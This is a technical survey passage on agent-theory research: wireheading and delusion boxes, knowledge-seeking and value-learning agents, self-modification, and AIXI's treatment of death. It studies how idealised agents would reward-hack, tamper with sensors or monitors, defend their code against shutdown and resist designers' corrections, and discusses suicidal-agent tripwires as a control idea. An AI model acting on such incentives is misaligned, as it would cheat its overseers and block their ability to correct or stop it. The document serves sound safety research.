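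In an interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained that an agent can easily fake rewards but not knowledge. It can't learn anything new by writing its own observations, since it already knows what it will write. He suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking its observations.

He also considered how such an agent might still deceive itself. If it aimed to predict all its possible futures, it could enter a trap where every action led to the same observation, making its predictions perfect. But a knowledge-seeking agent would assign no value to the trap because it would learn nothing there.

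### How far the argument holds

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. The calculation for the reward-seeking agent is simple enough to check by hand. Its weak point is the assumption that the agent has already explored its environment and raised P(DB) as high as necessary. AIXI does not always explore that much, and with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, it might never try the actions that would reveal the box. The argument therefore shows that AIXI will use a delusion box once it is sufficiently sure that there is one, but not that it will always find one. Such a prior would be little help to a designer, because it may also stop AIXI from discovering how to do its job.

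Ring and Orseau make a weaker claim about the knowledge-seeking agent. They argue it only for an ideal version that already knows the true environment and plans with that knowledge, although its utility still depends on the original prior. They expect an agent that must learn about its environment to behave similarly, but they do not prove it. Even for the ideal version, they conclude only that it will not use the box "consistently", which does not rule out occasional use.

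*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proves that, for a class of horizon functions, a learning agent's behavior becomes optimal in the long run. But Orseau later told Muehlhauser that this agent worked only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same results. In an environment with randomness, it could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. He admitted that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'".

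The problem is that the agent's utility function rewards improbable histories. Ten tosses of a fair coin make a history 1,024 times less probable, whatever the results, so they greatly increase the agent's utility, even though someone who knows that the coin is fair learns nothing from them.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, corrected this with an agent called KL-KSA. "KL" refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL-KSA looks for observations that will change the weights of its hypotheses, rather than observations that are merely improbable. If the coin is fair under every remaining hypothesis, another toss changes no weights and is worth nothing to the agent. A delusion box with a known output is worth nothing for the same reason. Orseau and colleagues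 proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

Aslanides compared the two kinds of agent in small mazes in his AIXIjs software. In one maze, he put a tile that produced random percepts next to the starting point. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

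Aslanides also ran 50 simulations of 200 cycles each in a maze without this tile. With a model that treated every tile separately, KL-KSA visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles on average, and the other two agents visited 86.9% and 72.7%. He attributes part of the gap between the other two to a difficulty in planning with a utility with no upper limit.

### Would a knowledge-seeking agent be safe for people?

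Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves "in accordance with its design". But nothing in that design refers to people, so an experiment that kills people has the same value to the agent as one that cures them, if it learns the same amount from both. Ring and Orseau describe the agent as interested in every part of its environment, which includes people and the things they want left undisturbed.

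Avoiding traps does not solve this problem. For KL-KSA, a trap is a situation in which the agent can no longer learn, so an action that is disastrous for everyone else doesn't lead to a trap if the agent can keep learning afterwards. The agent might leave people alone while they are a useful source of information, but this would not protect them once it has learned what it can from them or finds a more informative use for their resources.

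People would also have less control over a knowledge-seeking agent than over AIXI. Orseau describes his first version as completely autonomous because it needs no teacher. People can at least influence AIXI's behavior through rewards as long as it leaves the reward channel alone, but a knowledge-seeking agent has no such channel. If people tried to shut it down or rewrite its code, it would have a reason to resist, since it could no longer learn as it had planned.

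Knowledge-seeking therefore solves the delusion box problem by replacing the designer's intended task with the pursuit of knowledge, so designers who want a machine to grow food or treat patients cannot use it as it stands.

### Learning what to value

An agent that has programmed a delusion box has a record of this in its history. The reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents ignore this record when they calculate utility. Two other proposals from the same period use it, so the agent can have a useful task.

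In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that reward maximisation does not match human goals, because a reward-seeking agent will change its environment to get rewards, whether or not this achieves what its builders intended. He proposed instead an agent that does not know its utility function at the start. It assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions and updates those probabilities as it learns. To evaluate a possible future, it calculates how good that future would be under each function and weights each result by the probability it would give that function if that future occurred.

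*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, illustrates value learning with a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The right utility function depends on where the customer is, which the drone has to find out.

Suppose the customer is at work 80% of the time, and the drone succeeds in 50% of deliveries to the office and 90% of deliveries to the house. If it finds out where the customer is and flies there, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%. Now suppose it could also jam its location sensor so that the sensor always reported "home". If its rule for updating probabilities treated every reading as accurate, the drone would become certain that the customer was at home and would expect a 90% chance of success. It would therefore jam the sensor and take the sandwich to the house, which would be empty 80% of the time.

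A better rule would take into account that the drone itself had jammed the sensor. The probability that the customer was at home would then stay at 20%, and jamming the sensor and flying to the house would be worth only 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. The drone would do better to find out the truth. Dewey's proposal can therefore prevent self-deception, but only if the designer correctly specifies what counts as evidence about values. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter later tried to remove the incentive by constraining the agent's actions.

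### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) is the most direct reply to Ring and Orseau. His agent first infers a model of the environment from its history, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model.

Hibbard got the idea by thinking about his own motives. While he was writing, he couldn't see his dogs, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model of the house, not about what he could see at that moment. Watching a film would make him see and hear things that weren't there, but it wouldn't change his beliefs about the dogs, because he would know it was a film.

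He then worked through two small examples. In the simpler one, the world contains a hidden variable that is set at random to true or false every four steps and stays fixed in between. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its last action matched the variable's current value. It can observe the variable, but it can also overwrite its observation with any value, which acts as a delusion box.

If the agent keeps watching, it can predict the variable correctly in three steps out of four and has to guess in the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the variable and is right only half the time, for an average of 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. An agent whose utility depended on whether its action matched its observation would use the box, since it could set each observation to match its last action and score 1 every time.

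In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable it never observes. Three true-or-false variables follow a fixed cycle, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips and disrupts the cycle. The agent sees two of them and has to work out the third. If it overwrote its observations, it would not notice the next disruption, and its estimates would get worse. It therefore has a reason to keep its senses accurate without being told to.

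That reason depends on the 1% chance of disruption. Hibbard points out that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would learn nothing new from further observations. It would then neither gain nor lose by using the box. He also acknowledges that his two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid self-deception.

Hibbard proved that the agent would not replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, provided that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement.

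### What happens if the model is wrong?

The designer of Hibbard's agent has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model of the environment. Hibbard suggests using a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent later matches to something in the model. The description could include text, images or recordings. Until the model is good enough, a separate training function directs the agent to learn about its environment. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps searching.

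Hibbard accepts that this can't work in a completely unknown environment. He expects it to work in the physical world, because designers know a lot about that world even if they can't program all of it in advance. But he leaves the matching to algorithms he doesn't specify. The matching is easy in his examples because a phrase such as "the environment variable that is observed" fits exactly one variable.

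Matching a term in the utility function to the wrong part of the agent's model may be worse than finding no match. Suppose John Smith is in hospital and the agent matches "John Smith's health" to the readings on his monitor. The agent would have an accurate model of the monitor and no incentive to deceive itself, but it would still do best by tampering with the monitor. This would be wireheading through an object in the world instead of through the agent's own inputs. Hibbard's proposal removes the incentive to falsify observations only to the extent that the utility function refers to the right thing.

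Two years later, Hibbard replied to the concern about inaccurate models by arguing that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he wrote, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about agents whose models are generally wrong. It is less convincing for an agent whose model predicts events very well but does not distinguish a person's health from its usual signs, since that agent could be highly capable and still pursue the wrong thing.

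Even so, the idea of attaching utility to the world instead of to rewards soon influenced how others wrote about advanced AI. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reward maximisers aside, citing Dewey as well as Ring and Orseau. It instead considers a future AI with a utility function over "states of affairs", citing Dewey and Hibbard, and warns that such a function is difficult to specify.

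### Wireheading in a maze

Aslanides built a demonstration of wireheading into AIXIjs, which runs in a web browser. The agent plans six steps ahead and starts in a maze like those in his other experiments. It loses 1 point for each step, and a hidden dispenser gives 100 points with 75% probability in each cycle. If the agent steps on one particular tile, the program changes the agent's sensors so that every later percept contains the largest reward the software can handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>.

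At first the agent explores normally and looks for the dispenser. Once the special tile is within six steps, it abandons the search and heads for the tile. After it reaches the tile, every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent, in Aslanides's words, "loses interest in doing anything useful".

A much smaller reward would also have drawn the agent to the tile. The dispenser gives 75 points per cycle on average, so a tile that guaranteed 100 would already be the better choice for an agent that maximises reward. The agent goes to the tile before it has ever stepped on it, so its model must already include what the tile does. The demonstration therefore starts, like Ring and Orseau's argument, with an agent that knows about the opportunity, and it does not test whether an agent would discover wireheading by itself. Aslanides presents it as an illustration, and writes that for a reward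 maximiser wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational thing to do.

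## When would such an agent rewrite itself or let itself die?

A delusion box changes what an agent observes but not its program. A physical agent's program might change too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a robot that plugs itself into a terminal and patches its own code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. AIXI's equation cannot represent either event, because it assumes that the same maximiser will choose every action up to the horizon. Once researchers dropped that assumption, the agent's behavior depended mainly on how it values a future in which a different program, or nothing, chooses its actions.

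### An environment that reads the code

In Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), the agent takes an ordinary action in each cycle and also writes the program that will choose its next action. That program can be a copy of its current one or a different one. The environment can read the program but can't change it. An outside device of unlimited speed runs the code, so the agent has as much computing power as AIXI.

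Such an agent has to plan differently from AIXI. Because it may rewrite itself, it has to work out what its new program would do at each later point, even if that would be foolish.

An environment that can read the agent's code can also respond to it, sometimes to the agent's benefit. For example, a trading partner might refuse to deal with an agent until the agent rewrites its code so that it must keep its side of the bargain. An agent that can't change its code would lose the trade. But the environment can also offer the agent something in return for a change that ends its ability to pursue its utility function. Orseau and Ring call agents that can change themselves in this way mortal.

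### The Simpleton Gambit

In the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent more utility than it could get in any other way, but only if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that takes the same default action forever. An agent that maximises utility and is sure the offer is real will accept it. The agent's utility function determines what the environment would have to offer.

| Agent | What the environment can offer | When the agent accepts |
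|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The maximum reward in every cycle | Whenever it expects less than the maximum from its own actions |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet the goal | When they would arrive sooner than the agent could reach the goal itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Inputs that are easy to predict | Hard to say, because it has little to gain |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that its prior makes very improbable | When it could not find such improbable ones itself |

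The prediction-seeking agent is hard to tempt because a good predictor soon stops making errors anyway. The knowledge-seeking agent had no use for a delusion box, but it is easier to tempt because the environment can provide real information that the agent would not otherwise get.

The offer may also be false. LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that wrongly believes such an offer, gives up its ability to act and gets very little in return. Suppose a reward-seeking agent receives 0.6 per cycle, a real offer would bring it 1 per cycle, and a false one would leave it with 0. It should accept only if it is more than 60% sure that the offer is real. It can't try the offer out first because a simpleton, unlike an agent whose delusion box fails, can't go back to its task.

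Accepting a real offer is the correct decision by the agent's own standard. The designer loses an agent that could do useful work, but none of the four utility functions includes that loss.

### An environment that rewrites the code

In their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau went on to let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The environment now returns two things in each cycle, an ordinary observation *o″* and the program *c* that will choose the next action. The value of taking action *a* after history *h* becomes

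$$
v(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',\,c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w\,u(h')+v\bigl(h',\,c(h')\bigr)\bigr],\qquad h'=hao
$$

Here ρ is the agent's prior, *u* its utility function and *w* the weight it gives to that cycle. The important change is in the last term, where AIXI would use the value of the best next action but this agent uses the value of *c*(*h′*), the action that program *c* would choose. If the environment might replace the agent with a worse program, the expected loss lowers the value of every action that makes the replacement more likely.

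Ring and Orseau compare the four earlier agents with a survival agent. Its utility is 1 in each cycle in which its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, so it would refuse any Simpleton Gambit. It has some reason to explore, since understanding its surroundings helps it avoid danger, but it can lose that reason. Suppose an environment leaves the agent alone when it takes action 1, but deletes its program for one cycle when it takes action 0. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it will never take action 0 again. If the world then changes and action 0 becomes harmless, or even necessary for survival, the agent will never find out.

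Their main result is that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. The argument has three steps:

1. While its code is intact, the agent can program the box to show the maximum reward. An optimal agent does so, and therefore gets 1 in every cycle.
2. If the environment replaces the code with a simpleton that sets the box to 0, the reward is 0 in every cycle.
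3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact. This is the survival agent's utility function, and since both agents look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

The original task no longer affects the agent's choices, because the box provides full reward whether or not anyone does the task. Only a change to the agent's code can still lower its reward, so the agent uses all its intelligence to prevent such a change.

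The argument depends on special conditions. Only two programs can ever be in place, the original and a simpleton that produces zero reward. The agent must already know its environment, and it must be able to falsify its reward without losing any other information, because it needs that information to anticipate threats. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they do not prove it.

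The condition on the simpleton matters most, because a reward-seeking agent protects its code only when it expects less reward under whatever would replace it. If the replacement program left the box at 1, the agent would lose nothing and would have no reason to defend itself. In the Simpleton Gambit, where the simpleton gets full reward, the same agent chooses to give up its code.

The other agents have more complicated reasons to survive. A goal-seeking agent can't see threats while it uses the box, so it might look for a safe state first. Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach one by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. It might also pursue the goal honestly, unless that is more dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent faces a harsher version of the same conflict, because information that would help it live longer also causes prediction errors.

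The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it must remain intelligent to keep choosing informative actions. But an intact agent that stays somewhere safe and sees only what it expects learns nothing, so it still has to investigate. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the agent "somewhat more timorous".

### When the environment can change the agent's memory

An agent's choices depend on its memory as well as its code, and AIXI has a perfect record of everything that has happened to it. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring treated memory as part of the environment, so the environment can alter it. They proposed a version of the universal prior that assigns probabilities to states of the agent's memory, and showed that in some environments an agent must act randomly to be optimal.

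Suppose an agent has to choose left or right twice, and it gets a reward only if its two choices differ. Between the choices, the environment restores the agent's memory to its starting state. An agent with a fixed rule has the same memory both times, so it makes the same choice and gets no reward. An agent that tosses a coin each time gets the reward half the time. AIXI never needs a coin, because its history is different in every cycle and a fixed rule can assign a different action to each history.

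Orseau and Ring also found that it is difficult to guarantee trustworthy memories, even for an agent with infinite computing power. More computing power lets an agent draw more conclusions from its records, but if something has altered all of them consistently, the agent may have no evidence of the change. This weakens any safety argument that relies on what an agent has learned, including the argument that it will remember programming a delusion box.

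### Death as missing probability

AIXI's original mathematics already contains something that resembles death. Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. The universal prior includes these programs, so the probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

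$$
L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)
$$

Here ν is the model of the environment and the sum runs over every percept *e* that could follow action *a*. If the agent expects one percept with probability 0.7, another with probability 0.2 and no others, its probability of dying in this cycle is 0.1. This interpretation fits the definition of an agent as a rule that takes a history and returns an action, because if no percept arrives, the history stays incomplete and the rule never produces another action.

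Martin and colleagues then prove that, to an agent that maximises expected reward, missing probability is equivalent to a permanent death state with a reward of 0. This is because a future that never arrives adds nothing to the expected total, and neither does a future with a reward of 0 in every cycle. AIXI therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although its equation doesn't explicitly assign death a value.

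Suppose an agent knows its environment and expects to earn 0.5 in each of the next ten cycles if it stays alive. It can also take an action that will certainly kill it at once. Living is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so it prefers to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

| Reward per cycle while alive | How the agent values death | Ten cycles of life | Immediate death | Choice |
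|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, by default | 5 | 0 | Live |
| −0.5 | 0, by default | −5 | 0 | Die |
| −0.5 | −1 per cycle, set by the designer | −5 | −10 | Live |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, with complete probabilities, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every option loses equally. It does here, because the subtraction doesn't apply to death. In the last row, the designer adds an explicit death state to the model and lowers its reward along with the others, so the agent again prefers to live.

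Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, which makes death the worst possible outcome, but shifting them to between −1 and 0 would make it the best.

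They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI before it becomes too dangerous. Most tripwires require someone to specify a condition that the AI must not violate, and a clever enough AI may find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself, and would do so once it was able to, instead of improving itself further.

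Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant challenge. If self-destruction is easy, the agent will die before it does any useful work, but if it is hard, a capable agent may have a reason to harm whoever is keeping it alive.

### Why AIXI becomes confident that it will survive

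An agent that has to learn about its environment has a further problem, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses that differ only in its chance of dying in each cycle, which is 10% under one and zero under the other. Each time it survives a cycle, the odds of the dangerous hypothesis against the safe one are multiplied by 0.9. After ten cycles the agent gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of about 26%, and after 50 cycles about 0.5%.

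The agent updates in this way even if the dangerous hypothesis is true. Only dying would be evidence for that hypothesis over its safe counterpart, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that the relative weight of the true, risky environment never rises, and that it falls whenever the agent survives a cycle in which it could have died. In a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the probability of death on the path it follows approaches zero over time, however dangerous that path is.

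AIXI may still believe that it would die if it acted differently. Suppose that it can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is fatal. With positive rewards, it never jumps if it considers the fall likely enough to kill it. It learns nothing about the cliff by surviving where it is, so it continues to believe that jumping could kill it. An agent becomes sure that it is immortal only if it takes risks and survives.

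Even an AIXI that would avoid certain death might not be careful. After a long run of luck, it would accept a real risk of death for a slightly higher reward, because it would no longer believe in the risk. Ring and Orseau's survival agent would not make this mistake in the same way. Its equation lets it observe that something deleted its code and restored it a cycle later, so it can learn from a temporary death.

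### Three ways to value a change of goals

Whether an agent would change its own goals is a separate question. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system share it. Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it holds for only one of three ways of calculating value.

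In their model, each action has an ordinary part, which affects the world, and a part that selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent can make any such change in any cycle. Real machines would have fewer opportunities, but an agent that would not misuse unlimited access to its own goals would not misuse limited access either. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a program that changes its estimates as it gains experience still follows a single rule that maps histories to actions.

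A hedonistic value function judges each future moment by the utility function that the agent will have at that moment. An ignorant one judges the future by the current utility function, but assumes that the current policy will go on choosing the actions whatever the agent does to itself. A realistic one also uses the current utility function, and it correctly predicts which policy will be choosing the actions. If γ is the discount factor and *u<sub>t</sub>* the utility function at time *t*, the three values of an action are

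$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{current policy}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\Bigr]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{current policy}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Bigr]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual future policies}}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose a win is worth 1 and the agent wins 60% of its games. After the change, every result would be worth 1 to it, so suppose it would play carelessly and win only 10%.

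| Value function | Value per game if it enters the command | Value per game if it doesn't | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 | 0.6 | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.1 | 0.6 | Leaves its utility function alone |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because it will then be fully satisfied in every cycle. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher value for such an agent than always choosing the utility function that returns 1. Afterwards the agent might not mind being shut down, but it may also be harmful, since in the worst case it will care only about surviving to enjoy its utility. They leave open what determines which of these happens. The work on death suggests that one factor is the utility the agent assigns to death. If that is 0, a constant utility of 1 gives the agent a reason to stay alive.

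The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options because it expects to play as well as before either way. It might therefore enter the command by chance, or damage its own circuits without foreseeing any harm. According to Everitt and colleagues, agents are typically ignorant in this way when their design rests on the dualist assumption that actions can't affect the agent itself. AIXI is designed on the same assumption.

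The realistic agent evaluates the careless player by its present standard, under which winning 10% of games is worse than winning 60%.

### What the theorem for realistic agents assumes

The theorem is that if an agent's first policy is optimal under the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. The proof goes one cycle at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal and could choose a successor that would act badly after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so the successor is worth less than a copy of the original policy, and an optimal policy would not choose it.

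The agent may still rewrite itself in ways that preserve its choices, for example to run faster. Hibbard had already shown that a policy that never modifies itself can be optimal. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, even when it breaks ties arbitrarily. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might act badly in a situation that could never arise.

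The theorem also assumes that neither the percepts nor the utility function depends on how the agent has modified itself. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment reads the agent's code and rewards a particular change. Orseau and Ring's agents already used a value function equivalent to the realistic one, so an agent can foresee exactly what will happen, judge it by its present goals and still choose to become a simpleton. The theorem shows that a realistic agent has no reason of its own to corrupt its goals, but not that it would refuse a reward for doing so.

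The theorem also does not prevent wireheading. The chess agent would keep its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report a win after every game. The function would then return 1 each time without any change to the agent itself.

### Why the realistic agent resists correction

The theorem measures success by the original utility function, which may differ from what the designers wanted. Suppose that the chess agent's function counts a win even if the opponent's program has crashed, and that the agent has learned to cause a crash in 90% of its games. The designers notice and want to install a function that ignores such wins. The agent expects to score 0.9 per game on its present function if it stays as it is, and 0.6 if the correction makes it play honestly. It would therefore accept any loss below 0.3 per game to prevent the correction.

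This is the same calculation that stopped the agent from entering the command. In both cases it uses its present utility function to compare its future selves, and nothing in that comparison distinguishes a bug from a repair. The theorem covers only changes that the agent makes, so Everitt and colleagues infer from the value function, but do not prove, that the agent would resist its designers.

A realistic agent may also remove useful behavior that its designers built in. Extra exploration usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. It may also remove value learning if the designers implement it by replacing the utility function as the agent learns. The agent would judge each replacement by its current function, so it would prefer to become an agent that no longer learns.

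An ignorant agent would not resist correction, because it doesn't foresee that a new utility function will change its behavior. For the same reason, it has no protection against changing itself for the worse.

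## Can an agent be defined as part of the environment that computes it?

In the models of self-modification, the environment could read or rewrite the agent's code, but an outside device of unlimited speed still ran that code. A real agent runs on hardware in the world, and that hardware can break down and limits how much the agent can compute. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring therefore tried to define an ideal agent that the environment computes. They started from existing definitions of intelligence and moved the agent into the environment in stages.

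| Definition | Limits on the agent | Where its code and memory are | What runs its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's measure | None | Outside the environment | An unlimited outside device |
| Russell's bounded optimality | Those of a given machine | Outside the environment | That machine |
| The two combined | Computing steps per interaction, and memory | Outside the environment | An outside machine with those limits |
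| Space-embedded agent | None considered | In the environment | An unlimited outside device |
| Space-time-embedded agent | Length of the initial program | In the environment | The environment |

### Adding the cost of computation

Legg's measure doesn't account for how much time and memory an agent uses. AIXI scores highest on it, but a machine built like AIXI would compute forever without taking its first action.

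In 1995 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed bounded optimality, which takes the hardware into account. A program is optimal if no other program for the same machine does better. In each interaction, the machine runs the program for a fixed time, such as 0.01 seconds, continuing any unfinished calculation. If the program has not chosen an action by then, the machine outputs a default one. A utility function scores the resulting history, and the program's value is its average score over the environments it might face.

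Slow thinking therefore puts an agent at a disadvantage. A robot that needs 300 interactions to calculate the perfect way around an obstacle will perform 300 default actions in the meantime, and it may do worse than a robot that finds a passable route in two.

Orseau and Ring combine the two definitions. They keep a mixture of all computable environments but admit only programs that use at most *t̃* computing steps per interaction and *l̃* bits of memory. Those bits must hold both the source code and everything the program remembers. In each interaction the program receives only the latest observation, then outputs an action and the program that will run next. It can remember something only by writing it into its successor. Unlike AIXI, the best program by this definition could run on a computer, although no computer can work out which program it is.

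### Moving the agent into the environment

The combined definition still keeps the agent's memory out of the environment's reach, but a space-embedded agent has no such protection. It proposes its next program, which the environment may keep, damage or replace. The agent doesn't need separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write both in the agent's memory.

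An agent defined as part of the environment that computes it can in principle predict that people will give it more efficient code or new sensors. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, its computable variant AIXI*tl* and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can't make such predictions about themselves.

But an environment that can recognise an agent's code can also penalise the agent for it. For any agent, there is an environment that gives reward 0 forever if it finds that agent's code and reward 1 forever if it finds any other. No reward-seeking agent can therefore do at least as well as every other agent in the long run in all environments. In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, the agent could have reached heaven by choosing the other action. Here no action helps because the reward depends on the agent's code, so two programs that always act alike can receive opposite rewards.

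The last stage removes the outside device, and the environment runs the agent's code along with everything else. The environment now determines how much computing the agent gets, so the limit *t̃* is no longer needed. The agent may also be able to improve the physical machine it runs on. The definition becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi^*&=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)\\
V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})&=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})\,\bigl[\,w_t\,u(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)+V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)\bigr]
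\end{aligned}
$$

The initial program, π<sub>1</sub>, is the bits that the programmers write into the agent's memory, and π<sub>t</sub> is what that memory contains at step *t*. Π is the set of all possible contents, and Π<sup>*l̃*</sup> contains only those of at most *l̃* bits. ρ is the probability that the environment will turn the earlier contents into π<sub>t</sub>, whether a processor executes the code, a technician edits it or a fault corrupts it. The utility function *u* gives each sequence of contents a value between 0 and 1, *w<sub>t</sub>* is the weight of step *t*, and *V* is the expected weighted total of utility from that step on.

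AIXI's equation has a "max" for every cycle, but Orseau and Ring's equation for the embedded agent has a single "arg max" at the beginning. Once the initial program is in place, everything the agent does follows from the environment's computation. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, and that they too are part of the environment.

The limit *l̃* is needed because nothing is yet known about the environment, so the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. It represents the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the environment determines the program's length, so a further limit would be redundant. For example, the program might spread to other computers or lose most of its memory in an accident.

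### A pattern that tries to survive

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them.

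Suppose that the weights of successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With one initial program, the heart survives each step with probability 0.9, and with another it survives with probability 0.5. The chance of surviving *t* steps is 0.9<sup>*t*</sup> or 0.5<sup>*t*</sup>, so the values are

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{0.9}&=\sum_{t\ge1}\Bigl(\tfrac12\Bigr)^t 0.9^t=\frac{0.45}{1-0.45}\approx 0.82\\
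V_{0.5}&=\sum_{t\ge1}\Bigl(\tfrac12\Bigr)^t 0.5^t=\frac{0.25}{1-0.25}\approx 0.33
\end{aligned}
$$

The first program is better, provided it is short enough. If it needed 900 bits and *l̃* were 400, the designer would have to use the second.

The utility function is part of the definition that ranks the programs, so neither program has to contain it. The winner may have no description of a heart in its code. The agent and its heart may also drift out of the agent's original square and across the grid. The utility function could instead depend on the whole grid, for example by counting the cells that are switched on.

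### Is the result still an agent?

A third initial pattern could be a thick wall that never reacts to anything but keeps the heart safe with probability 0.95 per step. Its value is 0.475/0.525, or about 0.90, so by the definition it is the best of the three, although it doesn't perceive anything or make decisions.

In his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said some people had a similar worry, that choosing the best block of bits was too general and lost the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He replied that the framework does allow for stones, which ignore their inputs and always output the same thing, but that the real world is like this too. He asked how anyone could identify an artificial general intelligence as a single entity if it copied itself and split into many parts on different computers.

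This is a good defence of the definition's realism, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint that the definition gives no way to tell agents from other things. Orseau and Ring also leave open where the boundary between agent and environment lies and what it means for an agent to die. Hutter later sided with the critics. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but because it makes so few assumptions, they are "not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence".

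The framework is very difficult to use. When people told Orseau it was too difficult, he answered, "Don't blame the framework, blame the real world". The 2012 paper gives no algorithm for finding or approximating the best initial program, and no proof that any agent's predictions or behavior converge to the right ones. AIXI's theory at least has a computable variant and convergence results for prediction. A designer would also need a good estimate of ρ, which amounts to a model of the universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. They also grant that for narrow AI their definition may be a step backward from Russell's, because it hides the agent's actions inside the environment and makes them harder to reason about.

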